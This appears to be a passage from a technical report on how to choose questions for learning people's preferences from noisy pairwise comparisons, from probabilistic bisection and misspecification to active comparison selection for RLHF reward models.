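Probabilistic bisection adapts binary search to answers with a fixed error rate. It keeps a posterior over w and always asks about the median, the value that w is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose w starts out uniform between 0 and 1 and the error rate is 10%. If the person says w is above 0.5, the median moves to 0.72. If they then say w is below 0.72, there is a 72% probability that w is between 0.5 and 0.72, an 18% probability that it is lower and a 10% probability that it is higher. If either answer was wrong, later answers can still move the estimate out of that interval, which ordinary binary search does not allow.

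Each answer yields 1 − h(p) bits, where p is the error rate and h is the binary entropy function, so halving the uncertainty takes about 1.9 answers when p is 10%, 5.3 when it is 25% and 34 when it is 40%. A higher error rate multiplies the number of questions needed, but *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) reports that the estimate's error still falls exponentially with the number of questions.

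Nowak extended the idea to a list of N hypotheses. His method gives every hypothesis a weight and asks the question on which the weighted predictions split most evenly. It then multiplies the weights of hypotheses that contradict the answer by β, multiplies the others by 1 − β, and rescales. The designer needs only an upper limit on the error rate α, because any β between α and one half works. For linear utility functions and freely constructed options, the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis after n questions is at most N·e^(−λn), where

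λ = ¼ · (1 − β(1 − α)/(1 − β) − α(1 − β)/β)

Nowak's proof of this requires choosing at random between two neighbouring questions whenever no question splits the weights well. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, λ is 0.1. Reducing the chance of a wrong choice to 5% then takes at most 100 questions for a thousand hypotheses and 169 for a million, compared with 18 and 35 when answers contain no errors.

A simpler method asks each question of the error-free search several times and accepts the majority answer. For 18 questions and a 5% chance of failure, Nowak's formula requires 37 repetitions of each, or 666 answers, but a direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that seven repetitions are enough, or 126 answers. Every majority answer has to be right, so a longer search needs more repetitions of each question. This adds a logarithmic factor to the number of answers. Nowak's weighted method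 avoids this factor, and he conjectures that no method based on repetition can remove it.

### Logistic noise

For two flats with threshold t, the difference in utility is s·(w − t), where s depends on how different the flats are. "A or B?" has t = 0.5 and s = 2, the largest value possible when scores run from 0 to 1. Close to the threshold, the logistic formula gives

P(correct answer) ≈ ½ + γ·s·|w − t|/4

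With γ = 5, a person with w = 0.6 answers "A or B?" correctly 73% of the time, and each answer gives 0.16 bits of information. A person with w = 0.51 answers correctly 52.5% of the time, and each answer gives only 0.0018 bits. Being ten times closer to the threshold of w = 0.5 reduces the information nearly a hundredfold.

Once the estimate of w is accurate to within ε, any threshold that splits the remaining range is also within about ε of w. Each answer then provides on the order of ε² bits, so halving the range again takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. Each halving takes about four times as many answers as the one before, so the last halving accounts for most of the total, which also grows like 1/ε².

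| Permitted error in w | No errors | 10% constant noise | Logistic noise, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | about 5 | about 4 |
| 0.01 | 6 | about 11 | about 400 |
| 0.001 | 9 | about 17 | about 40,000 |

The constant-noise column gives the minimum number of questions, calculated by dividing the number of bits needed by 0.531. The logistic column gives the number of questions after which the typical error of the best estimate falls to the stated size, if every question has its threshold at w. At low accuracy, the two kinds of noise require about the same number of questions, because early questions compare very different flats.

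Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, describe the general case. Suppose that near the threshold, the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by an amount proportional to |w − t|^(k−1). The smallest error that any method can guarantee after T answers is then, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to

T^(−1/(2k − 2))

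Logistic noise has k = 2, so the error falls like 1/√T. If people were close to indifferent over a wider range, with k = 3, halving the error would take 16 times as many answers. As k approaches 1, the noise becomes constant, meaning the probability of a given answer jumps at the threshold instead of crossing one half gradually, and the error falls exponentially.

Older methods with this rate required k and the size of the errors to be known in advance, but Ramdas and Singh's method doesn't. It divides the available questions into equal rounds, spreads each round's thresholds evenly over the current interval, and finds the value of w that best fits the answers. The next round searches an interval half as wide around that value. Probabilistic bisection can also be extended to varying error rates, and *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (2016) proves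 that the extended version comes arbitrarily close to the 1/√T rate.

*Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* gives a method of choosing questions that provably improves on passive learning even when error rates can come arbitrarily close to one half. Predictions improve faster than the estimate of w, because an error of ε in w affects only a fraction of questions proportional to ε, and the person's answers to those questions are nearly random. According to *Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010), Castro and Nowak proved that the best possible rate for the excess risk, the extra probability of mispredicting an answer, is 1/T when k = 2.

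Convergence would still be slow if people rated options instead of comparing them. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied how to find the best setting of continuous controls and found the same convergence rate for noisy measurements of utility as for noisy comparisons.

Recommending an item from a fixed list often requires far less accuracy. A person with w = 0.9 answers "A or C?" wrongly 18% of the time, and the majority of five answers is right with probability 0.95. For someone with w = 0.61, the same reliability would take about 4,300 answers, but recommending the wrong flat would lower that person's utility by only 0.01.

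### Repetition with a majority vote

Ge and colleagues adapt their axis-by-axis binary search to noisy answers by asking each halving question T times. If a clear majority of the answers favours one half, the system keeps that half. If the answers split almost evenly, the true weights are probably close to the cut, so the system takes the cut as its estimate for that axis and moves to the next.

To set T, they consider weights at a distance of ε/√(m − 1) from the cut, half the final width of the box on each of the m − 1 axes. A person with these weights answers correctly with probability p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)), where F is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Near zero, F rises with slope ¼, so

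p₀ − ½ ≈ ε / (4√(m − 1))

The number of votes needed to detect such a small majority is proportional to one over its square:

1/(p₀ − ½)² ≈ 16(m − 1)/ε²

For six weights and an error of 0.05, this is 32,000. The proof multiplies it by 4 and by the logarithm of one over the permitted chance of a wrong vote. For 25 questions and a 5% overall chance of failure, that gives about 800,000 repetitions of each question, or 20 million answers in total. These figures assume γ = 1. With γ = 5 they are 25 times smaller, but the total is still 800,000 answers. Many of these answers are unnecessary, because early cuts are usually far from the true weights and a few repetitions would be enough.

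Ge and colleagues' theorem gives only the number of repetitions per question, but in the proof they also multiply by the number of questions, which is of the order of m·log(√m/ε). The total number of answers therefore grows like m²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Their corollary for logistic noise states only that the number of answers is polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where δ is the chance of failure. This is correct, but in the proof they replace 1/(p₀ − ½)² with exp(−ε/√(m − 1)), a different quantity that never exceeds 1, and get a figure of order √m/ε, which is too small.

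This matters for their claim that choosing questions needs far fewer answers than passive learning. For passive data, they give a bound for maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. If the pairs are varied enough, the distance from the true weights after n answers is at most

constant × √((m + log(1/δ))/n)

Reaching an error of ε then takes on the order of m/ε² answers, fewer than the corrected figure for repetition. (Their comparison also measures the passive error as a squared distance but the active error as a distance.) Comparing these guarantees doesn't show which method works better in practice. Active learning still has one clear advantage, which is that the system can ensure the pairs are varied.

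### Even odds in the most uncertain direction

Canal and colleagues proposed a rule that avoids deliberate repetition. It has two parts:

1. The two answers should be equally likely under the current posterior.
2. The cut should run across the direction in which the posterior has the largest variance.

They prove a lower limit on the information gain of such a question, which rises with k·σ, where k measures how reliably the person answers and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity that determines the answer. For two nearly identical options σ is tiny, so pairs such as J and L are rejected under this rule, as they are under information gain. With a fixed list of options, the system chooses the pair with the highest k·σ after subtracting a penalty for uneven odds.

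Canal and colleagues measure progress by the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, raised to the power 1/d for d dimensions. If the posterior is equally wide in all directions, this is the variance in each. They prove that the expected number of questions needed to bring it below a threshold v is at most of the order of

d·log(1/v) + d²·log(1/v)/(v·k_min²)

where k_min is the lowest reliability of any question, for a pair of fixed size. Since v is a squared length, the second term is another case of the 1/ε² rate. As errors disappear, k_min grows without limit and only the first term remains, which matches the minimum of order d·log(1/v) for any method.

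That minimum contains no penalty for noise. Canal and colleagues suspect that a better proof would add one, and the one-dimensional results support this if there is a limit to how different the options can be. For now, the two limits are far apart. For four dimensions, answers as reliable as those to "A or B?" with γ = 5, and a target standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction, their more exact formulas put the expected number of questions between 9 and about 3.4 million.

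The rule did much better in simulations than the upper limit suggests. Canal and colleagues placed 10,000 foods in a four-dimensional space, using about 958,000 human judgments of which foods are similar, and simulated people who each answered 80 questions. The rule's estimates were about as accurate as those from maximising information gain, and clearly more accurate than those from random questions. A version that needs less computation, which puts the cut through the posterior's mean, did equally well.

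Random questions beat Jamieson and Nowak's ranking method with repeated questions and majority votes. They had the advantage that preferences were estimated with a posterior, which uses every answer, while a majority vote ignores the size of the majority. All methods became less accurate when the simulated errors followed a normal distribution instead of the assumed logistic one, but their order by accuracy stayed the same.

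### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Fisher information measures how much the probability of an answer changes with the unknown weights. For w and logistic noise, each answer contributes

p(1 − p)·γ²·s²

where p is the probability that the person picks the first option. After many answers, the typical error of the best estimate is about one over the square root of the total. "A or B?" contributes at most ¼ · 25 · 4 = 25, when the person is indifferent, so n answers give a typical error of 0.2/√n. An error of 0.01 therefore takes 400 answers, as in the table above. "J or L?" has a value of s ten times smaller and contributes a hundred times less.

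With several weights, Fisher information is a matrix. Each answer adds p(1 − p)·γ²·ΔΔᵀ to it, where Δ is the vector of score differences between the two options and ΔΔᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of Δ. The eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix measure the information about the weights along a set of perpendicular directions, and the smallest eigenvalue belongs to the direction with the least information.

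D-optimal design selects the questions that maximise the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues. This minimises the volume of the region in which the weights probably lie. Once the matrix has no zero eigenvalue, adding a question multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) · V

where V is the current variance of the estimated difference in utility, multiplied by γ². The best next question therefore combines even odds with a very uncertain difference in utility, much like the rule of Canal and colleagues. A drawback is that p depends on the weights the system is trying to learn, so the system has to use its current estimate, which may be poor early on.

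Fisher information also gives a rough estimate of how many answers the four-dimensional example needs. If each answer contributes 25 units of information and the questions cover all four directions equally, n answers provide 25n/4 units per direction. A standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction requires 1/0.05² = 400 units, or about 64 answers.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, show what happens when questions don't cover all directions. They estimate how much a person values different amounts of money from choices between lotteries. (They cite evidence that people facing the same risky choice again decide the same way about 75–85% of the time.) The unknowns are the utilities of N amounts, with the lowest fixed at zero. After K answers, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate is, with high probability, at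 most of the order of

√(N/(λ_min·K))

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ΔΔᵀ over all questions. If λ_min is zero, some error may remain however many answers the system collects. For instance, if every pair of flats has the same floor area, no number of answers reveals how much the person values space.

The same thing can happen with just commute and rent if γ is also unknown. The unknowns are then γw and γ(1 − w), and "A or B?" reveals only the difference between them. Other questions can separate the two:

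| Questions | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| only "A or B?" | 0 |
| half "A or B?", half "A or C?" | 0.008 |
| half "A or B?", half "E or F?" | 0.086 |

Adding "A or C?" helps only a little, because it also trades commute against rent in similar proportions. Flat E is better than F on both commute and rent, so how often the person mistakenly chooses F indicates the scale of the utilities. By Chen and Liu's bound, adding "E or F?" gives the same accuracy with about one eleventh as many answers as adding "A or C?". This works only if γ is the same for every pair.

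Chen and Liu suggest that the next question's difference vector should point mainly in the direction about which the earlier questions give the least information. This is close to E-optimal design, which maximises the smallest eigenvalue instead of the determinant. A question whose difference vector is a linear combination of earlier ones cannot raise a zero eigenvalue. To learn a curved utility function in finer detail, Chen and Liu propose rounds of questions with perpendicular difference vectors, each followed by a question that introduces one new amount of money.

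Their bound does not guarantee that this schedule converges. They treat λ_min as fixed while N grows, but the squared entries of a difference between two lotteries sum to at most 2. The N − 1 eigenvalues therefore sum to at most 2, so the smallest, λ_min, is at most 2/(N − 1). The bound tends to zero only if K grows faster than N², whereas the schedule produces about N²/2 questions. The bound is also too loose for planning an interview, since it contains a factor of 2 + 2e^(2γ), which is about 44,000 for γ = 5.

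### When the person has to use the options

Some systems learn a person's preferences by having them experience the options being compared. A music service, for example, might play two songs and observe which one the listener prefers, so the listener has to sit through both. Researchers call this problem a dueling bandit. In each of T rounds, the system presents two options and learns which one the person prefers. It tries to minimise regret, the total over all rounds of how much worse the presented options are than the person's favourite. The guarantee of Astudillo and colleagues, by contrast, covers only the loss from the final recommendation.

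Suppose the person picks the favourite over a rival with probability ½ + g, and each presentation of the rival costs g. Ruling out the rival with a 1/T chance of error takes about ln T/(2g²) comparisons, which together cost

g · ln T/(2g²) = ln T/(2g)

Regret therefore grows like (n/g)·log T for n such rivals. A close rival takes many more comparisons to rule out, but each comparison adds less regret.

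Over 1,000 rounds, a rival with g = 0.25 takes about 55 comparisons to rule out, for a total regret of 14. With g = 0.025 it would take about 5,500 comparisons, more than the 1,000 available, but even presenting this rival in every round adds only 25 to regret. Regret is highest for rivals in between. With g = 0.06, ruling out the rival takes about 960 comparisons and adds about 58. In the worst case, regret therefore grows only like √(T·log T), and the average regret per round tends to zero even if the system never learns which of two close options is better.

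Minimising regret also changes which questions are worth asking. For a person with w = 0.5, "A or B?" gives the most Fisher information about w, but both flats are worse than C. A system that must keep regret low will soon stop presenting this pair, even though its estimate of w then improves more slowly.

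## Answers that no fixed utility function explains

Asking more questions corrects errors only if the errors are independent and the person's utility function stays the same. Real answers can violate these conditions in several ways, and a system may then become more confident with every answer without becoming more accurate.

### What repetition cannot cure

Repeating a question does not correct a persistent error, because the person makes the same mistake each time. Suppose a flat-hunter with w = 0.3 has overlooked a service charge and believes that flat A scores 0.8 on rent instead of 0. He thinks A is worth 0.86, so he picks it over C every time. A system that assumes each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and asks three times, raises its probability that w is above 0.6 from 0.4 to 0.998. It then recommends A, which is his least favourite of the three flats once the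 service charge is counted. Asking him to choose between B and C would expose the problem, because he would pick B, which requires w to be below 0.4.

Answers can also be consistent and still fit no utility function of the assumed form. For example, some people would prefer a flat that scores 0.45 on both commute and rent to either A or B, but no linear utility function ranks it above both. This is called misspecification, a term that also covers wrong assumptions about errors. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) considers two wrong assumptions of this kind, unmodelled outliers and a wrong noise distribution.

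Preferences may also change during the interview. A person might consider only the rent for ten comparisons, then try the commute and answer according to w = 0.7 from then on. A system that weights all answers equally will estimate an intermediate w that describes neither period. Chen and Liu distinguish a utility function that varies with circumstances from mistakes in reporting a fixed one, since both make people answer the same question differently at different times.

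Finally, a forced choice hides a person's lack of preference. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) cites two explanations for this lack. People may be unable to discern small differences in utility, as Luce proposed in 1956, or they may have several conflicting utility functions, as Moulin proposed in 1985. Suppose one partner in a couple has w = 0.9 and the other has w = 0.1. They can't agree between flats A and B, so they toss a coin. Their answers look like those of a single person with w = 0.5, who is indifferent between the flats. But if A's rent score rises to 0.1, the indifferent person comes to prefer A, while the couple still disagrees.

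### How adaptive questions lock in an error

Suppose a system can ask whether w is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, using a different pair of flats for each threshold. It assumes each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, starts with a uniform belief about w, and always asks the question with the highest information gain. The person has w = 0.75 and always answers correctly except on "A or B?", which tests whether w is above 0.5. He has confused B with a nearby flat that scores 0.7 on commute, so he always picks B. He is wrong on one question in nine, which is close to the assumed error rate.

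The system starts with "A or B?", and the wrong answer suggests that w is below 0.5. It next asks about 0.3 and 0.4, and the person truthfully answers "above" both times. The probability that w is between 0.4 and 0.5 is now 59%. From then on, the system alternates between the questions about 0.5 and 0.4 and gets the same two answers each time. After ten questions, that probability is 99.97%. The system recommends C, which is worth 0.6 to this person, although A is worth 0.75.

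Answers to the questions about 0.6 and 0.7 would have contradicted this belief, but the system never asks those questions because it predicts that they would provide little information. Asking all nine questions once gives the true range, 0.7 to 0.8, a probability of 73%, and asking them all again raises that probability to 96%. Choosing questions at random approaches the same result over a long interview, because each of the nine comes up about equally often.

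Banning repeated questions would fix the adaptive system's problem here, because the system would have to ask about 0.6 and 0.7. But if several pairs include flat B, the same confusion can affect all of them.

### What the posterior converges to

When no w produces the person's answers, the posterior generally concentrates on the w whose predictions fit them best. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of bits per answer lost by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If f(q) is the share of the interview spent on question q, the best-fitting w minimises

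Σ f(q) · KL(true answers to q, answers to q predicted by w)

In the example, the person always gives the same answer to a given question. A w that gives this answer probability 0.9 loses 0.15 bits, and one that gives it probability 0.1 loses 3.32 bits.

| Questions asked | Loss if w is 0.4–0.5 | Loss if w is 0.7–0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all nine equally often | 0.86 bits | 0.50 bits |
| only 0.4 and 0.5, equally often | 0.15 bits | 1.74 bits |

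The true range fits best in the first row, and the wrong range fits best in the second. The adaptive system therefore finds the w that best fits the answers it collects, but which w fits best depends on the questions it chooses.

Berk proved a theorem about such limits in 1966. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) contrasts his setting with one in which the learner's own actions affect the data. For that case, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a steady state in which each action is the best one given the learner's belief, and the belief best fits the data those actions generate. The system that alternates between 0.4 and 0.5 has reached such a state.

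The system can have more than one steady state. If it had started with the question about 0.6, it would have asked about 0.8 and 0.7 next and closed in on the true range without asking the misread question. In an economic model with random outcomes, *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) finds that beliefs can converge to any of several stable values, each with positive probability.

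Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this problem in adaptive experiments. They found that misspecification predicts biased learning, and that the bias is smaller for models that assume more random variation in the answers.

### Simulated people who break the assumptions

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested whether chosen questions still beat random ones when the usual assumptions fail. They simulated 50 people per setting, most with linear utility functions, and asked each up to 50 pairwise questions. One adaptive method chose questions to maximise information gain, and the other chose the question closest to the boundary between predicted answers. They then measured how accurately each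 method predicted answers to 1,000 further comparisons.

In one set of tests, each person's weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some began to consider only their most important feature, others began to use more features, and others switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both adaptive methods were more accurate than random questions. With five features, the information-gain method regained its lead within 20 questions on average, even after a complete switch. With ten features and a late change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse. All the methods' data included outdated answers, but the adaptive methods had also used those answers to choose questions.

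The results were also mixed when the simulated people did not use a linear utility function. When they followed a short series of if-then rules and there were many features, choosing questions by information gain was slightly more accurate than choosing them at random after 30 comparisons. With few features, both adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse. The adaptive methods' advantage shrank as the simulated people used more features that the system couldn't see.

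The advantage of the adaptive methods also depended on the type of noise. When the researchers added a random error to each difference in utility, information gain still beat random questions, even when the errors were large. But when the weights themselves varied from question to question, the adaptive methods had little or no advantage unless the variation was small. A likely reason is that when the weights vary, asking about more distinct options doesn't make the answers more reliable. For instance, if w varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls below 0.5 about 16% of the time, and the person then reverses their usual answer to both "A or B?" and "J or L?", although A and B differ far more than J and L.

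These simulations show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs with real people.

### Asking real people the same moral questions again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in varying order. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, excluding those who answered fewer than half of the questions.

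In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient. On three controversial questions, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated question. Individual stability on the controversial questions ranged from 50%, the lowest possible, to 100%.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. After each choice, participants had to confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They took longer over their unusual answers (for example, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one question). Answers were least stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as expected under logistic noise.

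But close calls may not explain everything. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| different people, all sessions combined | 77.7% |
| same person, different sessions | 82.7% |
| simulated person who always follows one rule, different sessions | 89.3% |

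Two models of the same person, fitted to answers from different sessions, agreed only slightly more often than models of two different people. The last row shows that fitting a model to about 60 answers causes some disagreement even if the person's preferences never change. However, the simulated person made no random errors, so the gap between the last two rows could come from such errors as well as from changing preferences.

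A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), looked for change over time. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney questions each. Six questions appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

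The researchers divided participants by the stability of their answers and of their fitted models. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. This gap alone doesn't prove that preferences changed, because random answers are also hard to predict. For the unstable group, predictions also got worse as the number of questions between the training data and the predicted answers grew, which is better evidence of change. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

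Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or become tired. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues point out that a system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that it can't tell which has occurred from choices alone. They recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

### "About equal" answers and tolerance margins

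A system can let people say that two options are about equal. Zilberstein and colleagues take this answer to mean that the utilities differ by at most δ, the same margin they allow for errors in ordinary choices. With δ = 0.05, choosing A over C means that w is at least 0.55. Answering "about equal" gives more information because it places w between 0.55 and 0.65.

The limit on the final error holds only if every answer is within the margin. The flat-hunter who overlooked the service charge chose A over C, although A was worse by 0.3. If the couple answers "about equal" to "A or B?", the system places w between 0.475 and 0.525 and excludes both partners' weights. A separate "we can't compare these" answer would avoid this mistake, but the system would learn nothing about w from it.

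People may rarely use the option to report indifference. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on hospital policies in which participants reported indifference in only 9% of their answers, and 54% of participants never reported it. They may have had clear preferences, or they may have been reluctant to admit they had none.

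### A budget for inconsistency

Instead of setting a margin for each answer, a system can limit their total inconsistency. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, by Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, gives each answer k a slack variable εₖ, which is the amount by which the answer may contradict the person's utility function. If the person picks x over y, the constraints are

u(x) − u(y) ≥ −εₖ, with every εₖ ≥ 0 and Σ εₖ ≤ Γ

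The version space then contains every utility function that can explain all the answers within the budget Γ. The system recommends the option with the highest worst-case utility or the lowest worst-case regret over this set. It chooses questions by the same standard, assuming that each question will get the least helpful answer. Vayanos and colleagues prove that the system can ignore the answer "about equal" here, because that answer constrains the utility function from both sides and is never the least helpful.

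If the true inconsistencies add up to at most Γ, the true utility function remains in the set and the worst-case guarantee holds. When the person with w = 0.3 wrongly picks A over C, a system with Γ = 0.3 concludes only that w is at least 0.3. C then has the best worst case, so he loses 0.1 instead of the 0.4 he would lose with A.

A persistent error can quickly exceed the budget. The same misreading also makes him pick A over B, which contradicts his true utilities by another 0.4. A budget of 0.3 now leaves only values of w above about 0.43, so the set excludes his true weight and the guarantee no longer holds.

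In 2013, Bertsimas and O'Hair proposed limiting the number of wrong answers instead of their total size. The method of Escamocher and colleagues similarly counts mistakes. Limiting the number protects against an occasional serious misreading, but Vayanos and colleagues argue that it is too cautious, because people contradict themselves mostly when two options are close. The better choice depends on whether someone is more likely to make one large mistake or many small ones.

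Both budgets are assumptions about the person. Johnston and colleagues assumed normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and chose a target confidence of 90%, which gives a Γ of 0.18·√K for K answers, or 0.57 for ten. Inconsistencies from a persistent misreading can grow in proportion to K and so eventually exceed a budget that grows with √K. The 90% is also only a rough guide, because the formula lets positive and negative errors cancel, while the slacks can't be negative.

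### Testing robust questions on real people

Johnston and colleagues asked online workers to imagine helping a hospital decide who gets a critical care bed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The options were 25 policies, described by outcomes such as life-years saved and survival rates by age group. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones, in either order, with unrelated puzzles between the two sets. The system then calculated one recommendation from each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two recommendations.

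Of the 193 people in the final sample, 155 expressed a preference, with 94 preferring the policy based on the robust questions and 61 preferring the alternative. Johnston and colleagues call this a 21% advantage because the difference of 33 people is 21% of the 155. The robust questions also gave a higher guaranteed utility, an average of 0.60 compared with 0.52.

This is direct evidence that adaptive questions can beat random ones with real people who answer inconsistently. But it doesn't show that the inconsistency budget helped, because the system used the same budget to calculate both recommendations. The final choice was also a single pairwise answer, subject to the same errors as the other twenty.

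### Tempered updates

A Bayesian system can make its belief change more slowly by giving each answer less weight. A tempered update raises the probability of the answer to a power η between 0 and 1:

new belief ∝ old belief × P(answer | w)^η

When two hypotheses predict different answers and the assumed error rate is 10%, an ordinary update multiplies the odds by 9 in favor of the hypothesis that predicted the person's answer. Tempering with η = ½ reduces this factor to 3, the same as if the system assumed a 25% error rate. Tempering protects against false confidence, but it may not correct the bias. In the example with the misread question about 0.5, the tempered system asks the same ten questions and still gives the wrong range a probability of 96%, compared with 99.97% without tempering.

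The criterion for choosing questions can also be made more robust. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises earlier methods for putting modified posteriors into the information-gain formula without a coherent account of how the model could be wrong. It instead derives a robust form of information gain from a worst-case decision problem and gives finite-sample guarantees.

### Random questions held out for validation

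None of these safeguards shows whether the model fits a particular person. To check this, the system can ask some random questions and not learn from the answers. The share of these answers it predicts correctly is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on questions from the same source, even if the model is wrong. Johnston and colleagues describe an earlier study that used this check with 330 people choosing laptop bags, and the heart-transplant study used it too.

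The accuracy estimate is imprecise for one person. If the true accuracy is 80%, ten held-out questions give a standard error of 13 percentage points. In the nine-question example, the wrong range predicts seven of the nine answers, or 78%, while the accuracy expected under the model is 90%. If a larger catalogue had the same proportions, the difference would exceed two standard errors only after about 46 questions. Testing many people makes it easier to tell whether the model is unsuitable in general.

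Another check is to repeat questions, which reveals random errors but can miss a misreading, because the person may misread the question the same way each time. If someone almost always gives the same answer to a repeated question and the model still predicts their answers badly, random error is an unlikely explanation.

The system should analyse the held-out answers separately, because answers to adaptive questions can outweigh them. Suppose that in the nine-question example, one question in three is random and the rest alternate between 0.4 and 0.5. The wrong range then contradicts only 7% of the answers, while the true range contradicts 37%, so pooling the random questions with the rest would leave the wrong range as the better fit.

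### When answering questions forms the preference

So far, this report has treated a change of preference during the interview as a source of error. Viappiani and Boutilier point to research in behavioural economics suggesting that people often construct their preferences while making decisions, and they consider helping people do this an important role for recommender systems. Someone who has never traded commuting time against rent may need a few comparisons to find out what matters to them. Viappiani and Boutilier add that a system still needs methods for learning preferences, whether the person had them before the interview or formed them during it.

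This is a good reason to ask questions, but it changes what the guarantees mean. If w moves from 0.3 to 0.7 during the interview, an accurate estimate of 0.3 is out of date. The system could give recent answers more weight, but if the change came from tiredness, it would give too little weight to the more careful answers. It could instead repeat a few early comparisons after a break, explain any contradictions, and let the person decide which answers to keep.

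The questions may also influence which preference the person forms. An interview mostly about long commutes could make commuting seem more important than an interview about rent would. Randomly assigning people to different sequences of questions and comparing the results can test this. Johnston and colleagues varied whether the robust or the random questions came first and found no significant effect on which recommendation people preferred (p = 0.43). But everyone had answered both sets before choosing, so the test could not detect an influence shared by both orders.

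## Choosing comparisons for reward models and language models

Developers of language models have to learn the preferences of many people at once. They show annotators a prompt with two responses, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a number. The training usually assumes logistic noise in the answers, so this number works like a utility. Developers then train the language model to write responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

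Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For any reward function, the best compromise between reward and penalty has an exact formula, and rearranging it gives the reward that a trained language model implies:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the language model writes response y before and after this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, the implied rewards differ by log 4, which predicts that annotators choose the first 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the language model until such predictions fit the annotators' answers.

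This differs from an interview with one person in several ways. Training usually treats disagreement between annotators as random error. Developers collect answers in batches, because waiting for each one before choosing the next question would take too long. A neural network computes its own features from the text, and these can change as it learns, whereas the flats had fixed scores for commute and rent. The language model (the policy) also changes during training and writes different responses, so the available comparisons change.

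The first methods for choosing these comparisons relied heavily on statistics. In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues used D-optimal design to fix all the questions in advance, and Scheid and colleagues treated the task as a search for the best response. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used D-optimal design to choose annotators as well as comparisons. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2025), Das et al. collected preferences on the most uncertain prompts. They proved that the resulting policy's loss falls in proportion to d/√T for d features and T labels, which is close to the best possible rate in the worst case.

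### Asking about pairs whose order is unsettled

Statistical designs of this kind favour pairs whose reward difference is hard to estimate precisely. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that precision matters only until the system knows which response people prefer. Suppose the system estimates the reward difference as 1.0 ± 0.8 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. D-optimal design would ask about the first pair, although the whole range from 0.2 to 1.8 is positive and its order is already settled. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule selects the pair with the largest

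remaining uncertainty = half-width of the range − |estimated difference|

This is −0.2 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the system asks about the second.

They also analyse a more elaborate method that divides the questions among the pairs in rounds. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the number of answers this method needs to order every pair correctly with high probability. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, that no pair is an exact tie, and that errors are independent even when the same pair comes up again. The main term of the limit is a number called ρ*. It is based on a ratio for each pair, which is the variance with which one answer, on average, lets the system estimate the pair's reward difference, divided by the square of the true difference. The largest of these ratios depends on how the questions are divided, and ρ* is the lowest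 value it can take.

For example, if ten pairs have no features in common, and the reward difference is 1 for nine of them and 0.1 for the tenth, then ρ* is 447, and the tenth pair accounts for 401 of it. A rule that estimates all ten differences with equal precision needs about 11 times as many answers, because it keeps selecting the nine easy pairs long after their order is clear.

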